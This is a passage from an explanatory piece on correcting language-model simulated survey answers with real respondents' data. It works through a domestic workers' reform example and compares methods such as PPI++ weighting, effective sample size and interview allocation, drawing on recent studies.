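The model predicts 66% support among the surveyed workers, but 49% support the reform. The prediction is therefore 17 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 65 − 17 = 48%.

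The same calculation can start from the survey. Let *Y* be a worker's real answer and *M* the model's prediction, each equal to 1 for support and 0 otherwise. Then:

***corrected support* = average *Y* in the survey + (average *M* among the 10,000 − average *M* in the survey)**

This gives 49 + (65 − 66) = 48%. The survey happened to include workers whose predicted support was slightly above average, so the correction lowers the survey's result by one point. The 10,000 simulated answers have no other effect on the estimate.

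Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, explain when this helps. With *n* surveyed workers and *N* simulated ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

Var(*Y* − *M*)/*n* + Var(*M*)/*N*

The survey alone has a variance of Var(*Y*)/*n*. If the model predicts individual answers well, *Y* − *M* varies little and the correction improves precision. In this example, the model and the worker disagree in 140 of 400 cases (35%), so Var(*Y* − *M*) is 0.35 − 0.17² = 0.321, while Var(*Y*) is 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.250. The corrected estimate is therefore less precise than the survey alone. The model would have to disagree with the workers less than about 27% of the time for this plain version of the correction to improve precision.

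A tuned version, known as PPI++, solves this problem by giving the model only as much weight as it deserves:

***corrected support* = average *Y* in the survey + λ × (average *M* among the 10,000 − average *M* in the survey)**

When there are many simulated answers, the best weight is approximately:

λ = Cov(*Y*, *M*)/Var(*M*)

The covariance, Cov(*Y*, *M*), measures how much real and predicted support vary together across workers. Here it is 160/400 − (0.49 × 0.66) = 0.077, and Var(*M*) is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, so λ is about 0.34. If the formula gives a negative number, the researcher sets λ to zero and ignores the model; if the result is above one, the researcher sets λ to one.

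The variance of the tuned estimate is Var(*Y* − λ*M*)/*n* + λ²Var(*M*)/*N*. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated support | Margin of error | Equivalent number of survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 49% | 4.9 points | 400 |
| Plain correction | 48% | 5.6 points | 303 |
| Tuned correction | 48.7% | 4.6 points | 445 |

The tuned correction improves precision about as much as 45 extra respondents would, which is useful if interviews are expensive. But we still can't tell whether a majority supports the reform, because the 95% range, about 44% to 53%, includes 50%.

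The correction depends on how well the model distinguishes supporters from opponents. A model that predicts 49% for every worker has the right average but adds nothing to the survey. Flattening is therefore a serious weakness even when the model estimates overall support correctly. Conversely, Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that a model can be inaccurate but easy to correct if it makes the same error for everyone.

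If *r* is the correlation between real and predicted answers, the tuned method makes a survey of *n* people about as precise as an ordinary survey of *n*/(1 − *r*²) people, assuming many simulated answers. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.2, which would make a survey of 400 people about as precise as one of 417. Doubling the effective sample size would take a correlation of about 0.7.

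The correction also depends on the survey being representative. If all the interviews are in one language, the corrected estimate will measure support among workers who speak that language, even if the 10,000 profiles include speakers of other languages. The correction also needs each person's answer about the reform, so a researcher can't apply it directly to a list experiment.

### Results of combining simulations with real answers

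Tests on real surveys have mostly found modest gains. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested four ways of simulating answers to three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used 100 real answers to correct each simulation. The table gives averages across the three questions:

| Type of simulation | Error without correction | Error with tuned correction | Change in precision, plain correction | Change in precision, tuned correction |
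|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers from the same survey | 35% | 2.8% | −37% | +1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on other surveys | 86% | 3.5% | −43% | +1.3% |
| Demographic profile | 56% | 4.3% | −32% | +4.0% |
| Profile with a description based on earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | −36% | +6.9% |

Errors are percentages of the true average. *Effective sample size* measures precision as the number of randomly chosen people one would have to survey to get an equally precise estimate without a model.

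The models contributed little to the fall in error. The 100 real answers came from randomly chosen people, so their average would have been unbiased without any simulation. The models added only precision, equivalent to surveying between one and seven more people on average. The largest gain on any question was equivalent to 14 more people, on diet. The models were small or are now old, so newer ones may do better, but they would have to be much better at predicting individuals' answers.

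Ye and Yoganarasimhan reached a similar result with digital twins on 68 questions and with simulated voters on 133. With the same number of interviews for every question, the tuned correction reduced the average squared error by 3.6% for the digital twins and 1.5% for the simulated voters. For about a third of the questions in each dataset, the best weight for the model was zero.

Bang and colleagues tested a simpler method, which counts the simulation as a fixed number of extra respondents. That number is *V*/*G*, where *V* is the average variance of one person's answer and *G* is the model's average squared error on similar questions. The best model counted as 23 respondents on 961 older questions and 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after its training. The weakest counted as six or seven. On surveys covering parts of Africa, Latin America and other populations that are less well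 represented online, even the best model counted as only 13 to 17 respondents.

This method gives the simulation more influence when the survey is small. Suppose a researcher interviews 50 workers, 49% of whom support a reform, and adds a simulation estimate of 65%. If the simulation counts as 23 people, the combined estimate is (50 × 49 + 23 × 65)/73 = 54%. Adding a simulation improves estimates on average across many questions, but here it turns a minority into a majority. For a single disputed reform, the tuned correction is safer because it uses the group's own answers to measure the model's error.

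Using more models barely improves the estimate. On the older questions in Bang and colleagues' study, the 16 models together were as informative as a survey of 25 people, only about two more than the best model alone. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been as informative as a survey of 207. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

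### Spending a limited budget

Real answers to other questions can improve a simulation. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 real results from the same survey. The simulation was equivalent to 31 respondents without these results, about 39 with three of them, and about 51 with half the survey (29 results on average). But asking people the target question is far more efficient. Interviewing 100 people on it adds 100 respondents, while interviewing them on the other half of the survey added the equivalent of only 19.

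If a survey has several target questions, it is better to ask fewer people all of them than to ask more people only some. With a budget of 50 answers per question, asking 50 people every question and adding the simulation was equivalent to surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the other half was equivalent to surveying 72.

The number of interviews can also vary by question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan recommend making it proportional to √*A*, where *A* is the variance that remains after the tuned correction, if all the questions are equally important and cost the same to ask. For example, if *A* is 0.25 for one question and 0.16 for another, the first gets 500 of 900 interviews and the second gets 400. They used past surveys to predict *A* for new questions. Combined with the tuned correction, this allocation reduced the average squared error by about 11% in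 both datasets, roughly the same as getting 11% more interviews. A researcher studying an affected group for the first time will rarely have such past surveys.

Another way to save money is to start from a good survey of the general public. The researcher adds the model's estimate of the difference between the group and the public to the public's real answer:

*group's support = public's real support + (group's simulated support − public's simulated support)*

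If 58% of the public supports a reform, and the model predicts 70% for the public and 65% for the group, the estimate for the group is 53%, which is five points below the public's real figure. This correction removes any error that the model makes equally for both. In Bang and colleagues' tests, it made the best model's estimate as useful as surveying 116 members of the group, up from 27. Putting the public's real answer in the prompt raised that number to 163.

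Those are the largest gains in any of these studies, but they may not apply to a group like domestic workers. The tests covered 20 familiar groups of Americans, such as women and Republicans, whose opinions pollsters publish every week. With a less familiar group, the model may misjudge how much the group differs from the public. In the example, if the group is 15 points less supportive than the public instead of five, the estimate will be ten points too high. A researcher can find this out only by surveying the group.

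The same answers cannot be used both to fine-tune a model and to correct its estimate, so fine-tuning on some of the group's answers leaves fewer for the correction. With 1,000 real answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using more for fine-tuning could improve precision but made the estimate less accurate and the results less predictable.

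Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, also use people's real answers. They train a second program on them to predict the human answer to a question from several answers by a language model. This reduced prediction error for population averages by up to 58%. But the method gives no margin of error with a statistical guarantee, so it is better suited to choosing survey questions than to reporting endorsement.

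As Gligorić suggests in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, the researcher can also interview more of the people whose answers the model predicts with the least confidence. Everyone must still have some chance of selection, and the researcher must weight the answers to correct for the unequal chances. Excluding workers whose answers the model predicts with high confidence would be a mistake, because some of those predictions may be wrong.

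Finally, a correction that improves the overall estimate can make the estimate for a subgroup worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the diet survey, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. If legislators might exempt workers without permits from the Maravel bill, the researcher needs to interview enough of those workers to correct the estimate for them separately.
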